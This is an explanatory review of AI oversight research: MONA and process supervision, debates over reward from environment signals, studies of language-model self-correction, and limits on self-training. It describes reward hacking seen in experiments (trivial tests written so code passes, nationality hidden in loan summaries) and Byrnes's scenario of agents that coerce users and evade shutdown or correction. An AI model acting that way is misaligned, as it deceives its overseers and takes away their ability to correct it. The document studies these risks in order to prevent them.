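Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks that when an action's effects take decades, the only real option is to base the agent's reward on its overseer's expectations. The overseer has to predict what will happen and decide how good it would be. For example, someone who cares only about human happiness might want an agent to help with basic science because it could one day improve cancer treatment. If the reward were happiness itself, the agent might wait 40 years to learn whether its work had helped, and Christiano thinks nobody can train an agent that way.

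Christiano would let the overseer watch an action's short-term effects before rating it, and would also train on any other available data. For example, a shop manager could see that yesterday's short delivery led to a complaint, but would still have to guess whether the restaurant will stop buying from the shop.

Small effects are hard to rate this way. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether a cup of coffee will make Alice happier in a year. Estimating her happiness with and without the coffee and subtracting gives mostly noise, because the errors in both estimates are far larger than the effect. Christiano suggests asking for a direct comparison *C(a, a′)* of how much better action *a* is than action *a′*, where *C(a′, a) = −C(a, a′)*. Two agents each propose an action, and each is scored on how much better its action is than the other's, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. Once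 neither can gain by changing its proposals, neither should propose anything clearly worse than another option it could think of.

This approach limits the agent's foresight to the overseer's. The overseer does the job of the value function in temporal-difference learning, but without the automatic correction that later rewards provide. Christiano hopes to get past human-level foresight by training agents to reason well over short stretches, which people can check, and then letting them reason for longer.

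### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether an agent can safely learn from its mistakes depends on how much harm a mistake does. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. For an agent running a shop, one lettuce order is low-stakes, but deleting the only copy of the accounts is not.

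When stakes are low, developers don't have to anticipate every tricky case. If customers change their habits, the agent does badly for a while, the developers retrain it on the new data, and the lapse costs little. Christiano's formal goal is that over *T* decisions, the system should fall short of one that does what people want by no more than:

*total loss = O(ρk√T)*

Here *ρ* is the largest loss one decision can cause, *k* is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and *O* means "up to a constant factor". Quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles this limit, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. The limit is useful only if *ρk*, roughly the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with the total at stake. Mathematicians have proved such limits for simpler learning problems but not for neural networks, where Christiano expects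 something similar to hold.

Slow outcomes make *k* larger. If the shop agent places one order a day and its developers need six weeks to see how an order turns out, it places 42 more orders before they can correct it. When the relevant facts take years to emerge, Christiano settles for a system that does as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what people know at the time. So even with low stakes, retraining works only if the developers have a good enough signal to retrain on, and when outcomes are slow, that signal has to include someone's forecast.

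Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world in which any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still ruin it gradually if people didn't understand what each step was for.

Christiano treats catastrophes as the other half of the problem. If a single decision can do permanent damage, even a perfectly accurate outcome signal arrives too late to prevent it. This is a reason to judge actions beforehand even when outcomes aren't misleading.

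### Judging how the work is done

The research organisation Ought argued more broadly for judging the process that leads to a result. In an example from Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an AI business adviser could learn from the returns on its decisions, which favours actions that look good in hindsight. Or it could imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor before the outcome is known, with AI tools to help the supervisor examine them thoroughly.

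People already trust some results because they understand how those results were produced. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had launched many such telescopes and kept the best design. Similarly, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can search for studies, discard those that are badly run or cover a different kind of patient, and summarise the rest. Ought wants to divide long tasks into short steps like these that each make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate or rate each one.

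Ought gives two reasons for people to judge actions before the outcomes are known. One is that training on outcomes makes AI better at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, than at tasks like predicting the effects of a policy over decades. The other is that capable systems will eventually game any measure of outcomes. A system trained hard enough to get good readings from a sensor will corrupt the sensor if that is the easiest way to get them.

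Ought also concedes that training on outcomes has usually worked better. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole on the final result outperformed systems that engineers had built from meaningful parts. Training the whole system almost always does better on any single measure, although the parts then lose their separate meanings. Judging the process also takes more expertise than judging the outcome. A textbook by the AI safety centre CeSIA points out that anyone can score a computer chip by its size and power consumption, but only a specialist can judge each step of its design.

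The term "process supervision" has become ambiguous. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, it means feedback on each step of a model's reasoning. David Lindner told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that people now often use it for training that rewards individual steps but still maximises the sum of those rewards. An agent trained this way can learn to take a step because it makes later rewards easier to get.

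### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method that removes this incentive. Most of the team, including Lindner, worked at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which means that the training is short-sighted but the judge looks ahead. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step. On a research task, Lindner suggests, this might be an hour's work where ordinary training would let the agent work for a day.
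2. It receives an immediate reward *rᴵ* for anything the step has already achieved, which is often nothing.
3. The overseer adds an approval reward *rᴬ*, a forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer gives it without seeing what the step leads to.
4. The training program makes steps with a high *rᴵ + rᴬ* more likely. Rewards from later steps have no effect on this one.

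Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead strengthen a step according to all the rewards that follow it:

*r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …*

Setting *γ* to zero leaves only *r₁*, so the agent gets no credit for anything its step makes possible later. The approval reward restores foresight only when it makes sense to the overseer.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. In ordinary training, the later reward reinforces the step that made it possible. Under MONA, that earlier step has to look good to the overseer by itself. It usually looks odd or pointless, so the overseer can reject it without recognising the strategy.

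Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The model earned rewards for correct tests and for code that passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, so that very simple code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

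In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. The summary for a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 and spending $61,113 included the phrase "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the one for an otherwise identical English applicant included "very little disposable income". After training with MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the model's decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

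The penalty for mentioning nationality had little effect on whether the model hid it. The follow-up post *MONA three month later* reports that the team once accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still hid the information. The team suspects that the model's earlier safety training had made it reluctant to discuss nationality.

The researchers designed these two-step tasks to provoke cheating, so the results show that the mechanism can work but not how well it would work for an agent running a business. Filan also asked why MONA didn't produce trivial tests, since a correct trivial test should get as much reward as a thorough one. Lindner answered that the language model grading the tests probably scored thorough ones slightly higher, and that the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA therefore needs a judge who at least slightly prefers the good step to the bad one.

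### What MONA gives up

The overseer's approval must not depend on the action's actual outcome. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make a loan decision from the main model's summary, and they based approval of the summary on that decision. The main model again learned to hide hints about nationality in the summary. An accurate prediction market could cause the same problem, because traders might notice the hints and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

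The safest way to judge a step is to ask only whether it would help the judge finish the task personally. This rules out plans that the judge could recognise as good but couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues usually recommend asking how useful the step would be if the agent continued the task. At the other extreme, the judge could carry out the whole plan in the real world and reward its results, which would make MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

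An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure, because Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it. Filan thinks some of the opening moves that AI discovered are better examples, since people saw their value only after playing on for about ten moves.

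The performance lost by using MONA depends on how much better people are at recognising good plans than at inventing them. Lindner often sees research proposals that he would never have thought of but can tell are excellent. Supporters of self-correction also rely on this asymmetry between producing and checking. Filan suggested measuring the loss by training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

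MONA also doesn't address cheating within a single step, such as flattering the overseer or writing code that just lists the expected test answers. Shorter steps limit this cheating but also limit the agent's ability to find good strategies. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent can't do irreparable harm. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time and save MONA for more capable ones.

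### Byrnes's objection to rewards from the environment

Silver and Sutton want to combine signals from the environment into a reward and let users adjust the mix. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) replies that agents trained this way would learn to pursue the signals even when this harms people. If a user wants to get fitter and the reward depends on heart rate, sleep and steps, the agent could force the user to exercise, drug the user to sleep, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on a Spanish exam result, the agent could bribe the examiner.

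Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't solve this, because the agent could coerce the user into reporting satisfaction. Adjusting the mix of signals doesn't help either. Byrnes calls the possible mixes a "snake pit" because he expects all of them to lead to dangerous behaviour.

These examples show that the behaviour with the highest reward would be terrible, but they don't show that training would find it. A weak agent would never think of bribing an examiner. But this does little to defend Silver and Sutton's proposal, because they want agents that find strategies people haven't thought of.

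Engineers currently handle such problems by training an agent, watching what it does, and changing the reward if they don't like it. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle to plan around. Such an agent would behave well until its overseers could no longer stop it. The outcome would then reveal the error too late for anyone to correct it.

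Byrnes makes this argument about agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He is less worried about the language models of 2025, which learned their behaviour mostly from human writing. But he saw more callous behaviour as developers used more reinforcement learning.

He finds MONA too limiting to be the answer. Rewarding an agent for improving the user's fitness over the next hour might remove its motive to take control, but it would also remove the long-term planning that makes Silver and Sutton's agents attractive. He agrees with them that AI with general human-level abilities probably needs long-term goals. He is looking for a reward that would make an agent care about people for their own sake, and says nobody has a workable plan for one.

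### The judge's own mistakes

When people judge an agent's actions before the outcomes are known, they pass their own errors on to the agent. Even a judge who is smarter than the agent can lack the information to judge its work. In an example from Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an agent solves a sudoku-like puzzle with several solutions and shows only part of its answer. The judge can solve the puzzle too, but may find a different solution and be unable to tell whether the agent's part belongs to a valid one. The agent could fix this by showing its full answer. It would be harder for an agent to show that a picture it made contains no hidden message, because no short proof of that exists.

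An overseer who foresees only some of an action's effects can judge it worse than one who foresees none. Filan raised this problem with Lindner, using the researcher Richard Ngo's example of an AI that is writing a book. After reading the first paragraph, the overseer correctly predicts that the book will sell well, but doesn't realise that it will do so as propaganda for AI. The overseer's approval then rewards the first step of a harmful plan. The overseer would have rejected the paragraph if they had foreseen the propaganda too, and would have had no reason to approve it if they had foreseen nothing. Lindner accepted that this could happen, but he thinks people are unlikely to predict a result well while missing how it comes about.

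An overseer who never sees outcomes also cannot find out how good their forecasts are. If the shop's manager wrongly believes that restaurants tolerate short deliveries, the manager will approve them, the agent will learn to send them, and nothing in the approval process will reveal the mistake.

Farquhar and colleagues tested imperfect forecasts in a small grid world, where an agent had to push a box into a hole. It could cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in a second box. Even with very noisy approval, the agent behaved well without cheating at some training horizons. But the researchers made the forecasts imperfect by adding random errors to correct ones, and such errors can cancel out over many decisions. A manager's mistaken belief about restaurants biases every decision in the same direction.

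MONA forbids rewarding an action according to its own observed consequences, but it leaves some room for learning from outcomes. The overseer can still study what happened in other shops, or commission research before giving approval. The overseer could also learn from the agent's own record, but this is riskier. If the agent had made its past results look better than they were, the overseer would come to approve of whatever produced them, and outcomes would again shape the agent's behaviour, only more slowly. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, a person has to find an explanation convincing before the agent learns from the result. For the short deliveries, that probably means the shop would lose at least one restaurant first, a loss it can withstand.

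## Can a model find and fix its own mistakes?

Researchers usually test intrinsic self-correction by having a model answer a set of questions, telling it to review its answers without outside help, and grading both versions against an answer key. Most studies then report the change in accuracy, which doesn't show how many wrong answers the review fixed or how many right ones it spoiled.

### The arithmetic of a second look

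Suppose a share *a* of a model's first answers is right. A review breaks a share *b* of the right answers and fixes a share *c* of the wrong ones. Accuracy after the review is:

*new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c*

Suppose the shop agent's review breaks 5% of its correct orders and fixes 30% of its wrong ones. If 60 out of 100 orders start out correct, the review breaks 3 and fixes 12, so accuracy rises to 69%. If 90 start out correct, it breaks 4.5 on average and fixes only 3, so accuracy falls to 88.5%. The agent reviews equally well in both cases, but in the second it has fewer mistakes to fix and more correct orders to break.

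A review therefore helps only if *c/b* is greater than *a/(1 − a)*. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this threshold rises steeply with accuracy. A model that is right 75% of the time has to fix wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it breaks right ones, and a model that is right 95% of the time has to fix them at more than nineteen times that rate. So a strong model can be a better reviewer than a weak one and still gain less from reviewing.

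*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to repeated rounds. If *b* and *c* stay constant, accuracy approaches *c/(b + c)* wherever it started. For the shop agent, this limit is about 86%, and each round closes 35% of the remaining gap. Starting from 60%, the agent reaches 69%, 75% and 79% in three rounds, but if it starts from 90%, it gets slightly worse every round. If the agent never turned a right answer into a wrong one, *b* would be zero and accuracy would climb towards 100%, even if reviews rarely fixed anything.

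Yang and colleagues compared these predictions with five rounds of review by eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and found a close match. The predictions assume constant rates, but *c* should fall because the mistakes that survive several rounds are probably the hard ones. The rates also depend on what the model is given. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when it was also given material that another model had written to help.

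### Early tests, with and without the answer key

The best-known negative results come from Huang and colleagues in 2023. They tested four models, all now long out of date. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then used the review to answer again. The questions were school arithmetic word problems from a test called GSM8K and multiple-choice common-sense questions. GPT-3.5 answered more than 1,200 questions of each kind, and the other three models answered 200.

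| Model | Arithmetic: first answer | After one review | After two | Common sense: first answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

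Huang and colleagues think GPT-3.5 did so badly on common-sense questions because the wrong options often sound relevant, and asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them. Milder wording sometimes reduced accuracy less. When the prompt only told Llama 2 to verify its arithmetic and explain, its accuracy after one review was 58.0% instead of 43.5%. But none of the wordings they tried made the reviewed answers more accurate than the first ones.

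By contrast, when the answer key was used to decide when the model should stop revising, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% in arithmetic and from 75.8% to 89.7% in common sense. Using the key sets *b* to zero, so even a model that picked new options at random would improve on a multiple-choice test.

Total scores are a limited measure of GPT-4's ability to fix its own mistakes. Its arithmetic score fell from 191 out of 200 to 183 after one review. Reitich notes that only nine of the initial answers were wrong, so GPT-4 may have made eight right answers wrong and fixed none, or made 17 wrong and fixed all nine. When the answer key was used to keep it from changing right answers, it fixed four of the nine. These tests therefore show that reviewing made GPT-4 less accurate, but not that it was unable to fix its errors.

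Huang and colleagues also objected to two ways of making self-correction look good. The first is to ignore the extra computation. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers scored 83.0% in arithmetic, compared with 76.7% for a single answer, but a majority vote over the same number of answers (nine) scored 88.2%. The second is to start from a weak prompt. In a writing task, an earlier method seemed to produce large gains because its review prompt explained the requirements better than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and the review lowered this to 75.1.

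Kamoi and colleagues found such problems in much of the research up to 2024. They argued that a fair test of self-correction must start from the best answer the model can give with the information it has. By that standard, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone makes models correct themselves in general tasks. They made an exception for answers that split into parts the model can check one at a time, such as a list of names that must all meet some condition. They also concluded that large-scale training could make self-correction work.

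### Training a model to revise

SCoRe, by Kumar and colleagues, is a good example of such training. When their starting model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, revised its answers to 500 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

In one study, training a model on examples of good revisions made its answers after a review at most 1.8 points more accurate than its first answers. Rewarding right answers on the second attempt didn't help either. The model learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged, which earns as much reward as real correction.

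SCoRe avoids this in two stages. In the first, the training program rewards only the second answer and keeps the first one close to what the untrained model would write. The model can then earn more only by improving on its first attempt. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

*bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)*

Here *r₁* and *r₂* are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is a positive number, ideally above 1. The bonus is *α* for fixing a mistake, −*α* for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 for a revision that does neither.

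After this training, the model scored 60.0% on its first attempts and 64.4% after revising them. Before training, revising corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all the problems and made correct answers wrong on 15.8%. After training, those figures were 5.8% and 1.4%. Making fewer correct answers wrong therefore accounts for 14.4 points of the 15.6-point improvement in the net effect of revising. In programming, however, where Gemini 1.0 Pro went from 52.4% to 64.6% by revising, most of the benefit of training came from fixing more mistakes.

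SCoRe also outperformed majority voting with the same number of answers, a test that debate had failed. With 32 answers per problem, majority voting alone improved accuracy by 7.4 points. When half of the 32 were revisions, accuracy improved by 10.5 points.

SCoRe uses an answer key or code tests during training. These gains therefore show that a model can learn from external feedback to correct itself, and can then do so on similar problems without that feedback. They leave open whether a model can learn to do this without such feedback during training.

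### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

A model can fix a mistake it hasn't noticed by solving the problem again and happening to get it right. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested how well models recognise and fix their mistakes separately, using 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but, when told to check its work, fixed only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised just 10% of its wrong solutions but fixed 29%.

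Li also argues that stronger models make deeper mistakes that are harder to fix. Li bases this on DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three models, which fixed only 17% of its errors (5 out of 30). The 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%, though, and overlaps with those of the other two models. All three models are old. Li also had them revise only wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how many right answers they would have made wrong.

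Whether a model corrects a mistake also depends on whose mistake it appears to be. In *Self-Correction Bench*, models often missed an error in their own answer that they would correct in a user's message. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that the average covers 14 open models without special training in reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4, the blind spot was 41.4%. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after the error made models more likely to correct it.

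*Cross-Context Review* therefore recommends reviewing work in a new session, where the draft looks like someone else's, but it doesn't measure whether this removes the blind spot. A related experiment suggests that hiding the draft from the model helps only a little. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), models wrote questions about the facts and calculations in a solution, then answered them without seeing the solution. They then caught 59% of wrong answers, up from 55%, and approved as many right ones as before.

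Samanta and colleagues mainly studied whether models can find where their reasoning went wrong. They had eight open models (the largest was GPT-OSS 120B) write solutions one step at a time. If a solution was wrong, the model had to name the first faulty step, go back to the step before it, and continue from there. When the researchers used an answer key to identify the wrong solutions, the method improved results by 15–31%, depending on the model.

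When a model went back and tried again, it succeeded 2.7 times as often if it restarted before the first mistake as it did if it kept that mistake. The larger models were better at finding the right place to restart. Samanta and colleagues had no certain record of where the mistakes were, so they relied on three Claude models to locate them. All three chose the same step in 68% of cases.

### What happens over repeated rounds

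Without the key, the models in this experiment had to judge which solutions were wrong. Only the solutions they rejected went through another round of correction. Across all rounds, the models rejected about 76% of the wrong solutions and approved about 75% of the right ones.

The averages don't show that, in later rounds, the models rejected more of the wrong solutions but approved far fewer of the right ones. This is probably partly a selection effect, because right solutions that the model finds convincing are approved and leave the loop early, so many of the problems left in later rounds are ones where it doubts even right answers. Whatever the cause, a right answer that stays in the loop is increasingly likely to be revised again, which may make it wrong.

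Overall, the process fixed 10.8% of the initially wrong solutions and broke 3.9% of the initially right ones. By the formula above, these rates improve accuracy only if fewer than about 73% of the model's initial solutions are right.

### Is a revision better than another try?

A model's accuracy may rise after a review just because the model got a second attempt. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* by comparing revised answers with fresh ones on 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They used five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For four models, revising gave no significant advantage over answering again from scratch, and Claude did slightly worse when revising. Tests with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern.

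On a more subjective task, the models read film reviews and estimated the rating from 1 to 10 that each reviewer had given. All five became less accurate when they revised their estimates. Claude's mean squared error, for instance, rose from 1.59 to 2.06.

Tao and colleagues also gave these tasks to non-experts. When they revised their answers, their average score in mathematics rose from 83% to 88%, and their error on the film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00.

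Tao and colleagues explain the failure by arguing that, without external information, a model can't become less uncertain about the right answer by looking at its previous one. Their human results count against this, because the people improved without receiving new information either. In mathematics, the people started from about the same accuracy as Claude, so they didn't have more room to improve. The failure therefore seems to lie in how these models revise, and training might change that.

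### Which tasks benefit

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging recent results. They tested newer models on tasks chosen to suit self-correction. In one task, the model had to set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list was met. As with a sudoku, a solution is much easier to check than to find.

Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 177 of 234 such puzzles at first and 219 after a review, correcting 42 of its 57 mistakes without changing any right answers to wrong ones. Mistral Large went from 35% to 65%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. These gains seem to come from real checking, since a model that just tried again would probably have gotten some of the puzzles it had already solved wrong.

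The benefits were smaller and less consistent on other tasks. On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, Haiku changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. It did worse after reviewing its clues in Codenames, a game where one player gives a one-word clue to help another guess several target words. Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, so it was barely distinguishing good clues from bad ones.

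Stav and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score 23 kinds of reasoning task by how easy each was to verify. The average gain from a review tended to be larger on tasks rated easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and fell by 4.3 points on recommending films. For a shop agent, fitting an order to the budget and shelf space is more like the logic puzzles, and predicting a customer's reaction is more like recommending a film.

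Some of the gains may come from extra thinking. For the open-ended reasoning questions, the first prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine", and the review then let it examine the problem at length. DeepSeek V3.1's score rose from 35% to 47% with this setup, which may not meet Kamoi and colleagues' standard of starting from the best possible first answer. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare reviewing with a majority vote over several attempts.

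### Correction before the answer is finished

All these experiments let the model finish an answer before revising it. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, can also correct themselves while writing it. Such a model might try one method, run into a contradiction and switch to another. Kamoi and colleagues distinguish this correction during generation from correction of a finished answer.

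The distinction affects how to read small gains. In Tao and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 got 94.8% of the mathematics questions right at first and 95.3% after a review. It may have found most of its mistakes before the test of self-correction began, so the small gain doesn't show that it is bad at finding them. The same may be true of Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in Stav and colleagues' experiments and now about a year old. On the open-ended reasoning questions, its review corrected 1.8% of all answers and made 0.4% wrong, raising accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3%.

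Phrases like "let me check" in a chain of thought don't prove that the model corrected a mistake either, since it may recheck a right answer several times or replace one wrong answer with another. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct measurement. It checks the model's answers just before and just after a revision in the chain of thought against the answer key. This in effect measures *b* and *c* inside a single response.

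A second pass can still help some reasoning models. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models, several of them trained for reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, corrected 130 wrong GSM8K answers and made 44 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 6.5 points. But Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 answers and made 31 wrong.

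Even the Phi result is hard to interpret, because the experiment limited the length of the reasoning. Phi hit the limit on 650 of its 1,319 first attempts and had to answer before its reasoning was complete. In those cases, a second pass may only finish the interrupted reasoning rather than correct a mistake.

A model makes more mistakes on harder questions, but it also judges answers less reliably. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Stav and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's review corrected 10.6% of all answers but turned another 9.3% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by just over one percentage point.

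### When to accept a revision

Zhang's results suggest that models shouldn't review every answer by default. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Accuracy fell most often on yes-or-no questions about a short passage, where 20 of 28 models got worse. The wording of the request mattered here too. Zhang tried five instructions with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check did the least harm, while forceful encouragement to switch answers turned many more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

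A model's overall score can also rise sharply even when its revisions spoil many correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 17% to 43% on GSM8K, but it changed 19% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones. The starting score is very low for this model on school arithmetic, so its first attempts probably understated its ability.

One possible solution is a gate, a small program that uses signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether a review is worth the risk. With Qwen 2.5 7B on the yes-or-no questions, keeping every first answer gave 80.8% accuracy, accepting every revision gave 72.3%, and using a gate to choose between them gave 86.0%. But a gate can also block useful corrections. Qwen3-Coder 30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on questions about cause and effect when it revised every answer, but its gate prevented all of this improvement.

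For each combination, Zhang also recorded a choice between never revising, always revising and using the gate. The chosen policy still did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 cases. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't always show that the gates were tested on questions outside their training data.

The best policy also depends on how much harm each mistake does. Zhang's experiments give equal weight to fixing a wrong answer and breaking a correct one. But a shop might lose far more by spoiling a correct order for its largest customer than it gains by fixing a small order. It should then require a higher ratio of fixes to breaks before letting the agent revise.

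Whoever builds a gate has to know which of the model's earlier answers were right and which revisions helped. Zhang had answer keys for this, but someone building a gate for a shop agent's decisions about customers would have to wait to see how those decisions turned out.

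## Can a model improve by training on its own verdicts?

Unlike SCoRe, label-free training needs no answer key. The training program computes rewards from the model's own outputs, for example by rewarding the answer the model gives most often. If this worked indefinitely, a model could keep improving on problems that nobody has solved. Information theory sets a limit, though it applies more narrowly than it first appears to.

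### What a closed loop cannot add

In a closed loop, a model repeatedly improves itself without new outside information about the target. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the limit for such loops in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. Let *X* be what the model should learn, such as how restaurants react to short deliveries, and let *Pₜ* be the model in round *t*. The model writes training data *Qₜ*, and the training program uses *Pₜ* and *Qₜ* to produce the next model, *Pₜ₊₁*.

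The derivation assumes that generation and training use no information about *X* beyond what *Pₜ* contains, and that any randomness in them is independent of *X*.

It also needs the data processing inequality, which concerns mutual information. *I(X; Y)* measures, in bits, how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. Suppose *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, as a photocopy depends on the author only through the original letter. The information that *Y* and *Z* jointly carry about *X* can be split in two ways:

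*I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)*

The second term on the left is zero, because the photocopy adds nothing for someone who has the letter. The last term on the right can't be negative. So *I(X; Z)* is at most *I(X; Y)*.

In the loop, the new model depends on *X* only through the old model and its data, and the data add nothing to the old model:

*I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ, Qₜ; X) = I(Pₜ; X)*

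The same holds in every round, so no later model has more information about *X* than the first. A shop agent with no information about how restaurants react to short deliveries could train on a million restaurants it had made up itself and still have no information about how real ones react.

The assumption is easy to break. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) reaches the same limit and lists three things that lift it: fresh human data, feedback from the environment, and a fixed checker that doesn't depend on the current model. A developer who measures accuracy against an answer key and stops training when it peaks also adds a little outside information.

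A checker that changes with the model is not an independent check. In one experiment in the same paper, a judge model had to infer its own marking criteria during training. Those criteria drifted, so its verdicts got worse even though the outputs it marked stayed the same.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound applies to information, and a model can become more accurate without gaining any. The clearest case is mathematics, where the axioms already determine which proofs are valid, so finding one takes computation but no information from the outside world. Someone with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty left to remove, so both sides of the inequality are zero and the bound rules nothing out.

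Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, illustrate this with a list of *n* positions, one of which contains a 1. The list fully determines where the 1 is, but a learner that has looked at only *b* positions has gained, on average:

*log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)* bits

Suppose an item is equally likely to be in any of eight positions in a list, so locating it takes three bits of information. Checking four positions yields two of those bits on average, and checking the rest yields the third, although the list never changes. A training loop can likewise turn what a model implicitly knows into answers it can give. The loop also isn't closed if something independent of the model decides what counts as success. A chess program can generate all its own games and still improve, because the rules determine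 who won.

A closed loop may not even keep the information it started with. In theory, training a model only to imitate its own outputs leaves it unchanged, because it already achieves the lowest possible loss. In practice, each round trains on a limited sample, and rare answers drop out. In Zenil and colleagues' simplest model, each round draws *N* samples and uses their frequencies as the next model's probabilities. The chance that two random outputs differ then shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/*N* per round. With 100 samples a round, that chance falls on average to about 37% of its original value after 100 rounds.

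### How little outside data may be enough

Researchers sometimes assume that outside data must always make up some minimum share of training. Zenil and colleagues show that this isn't necessary, at least in a simple model where each new distribution of outputs blends the correct one, *P*, with the current one:

*Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ*

Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *αₜ*, where *αₜ* is the outside share. The error shrinks toward zero if the shares add up to infinity, even if each share is smaller than the last. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and half of the original error never goes away.

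That calculation ignores the noise from limited samples. To remove this noise too, Zenil and colleagues add the condition that *Nₜαₜ*, the number of outside examples in round *t*, must grow without limit, where *Nₜ* is the total number of samples in that round. The share of outside examples can therefore shrink to nothing only if their number keeps growing. In their example, outside data make up 1% of the 99th round, but that round has 10,000 samples, so 100 come from outside.

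These conditions are sufficient for a blend of distributions, but neural network training is more complicated. The mathematical model also assumes that the correct distribution stays the same. A shop's customers, for example, change their habits, so an agent whose share of outside data shrank towards zero would eventually stop keeping up with them.

### What voting adds

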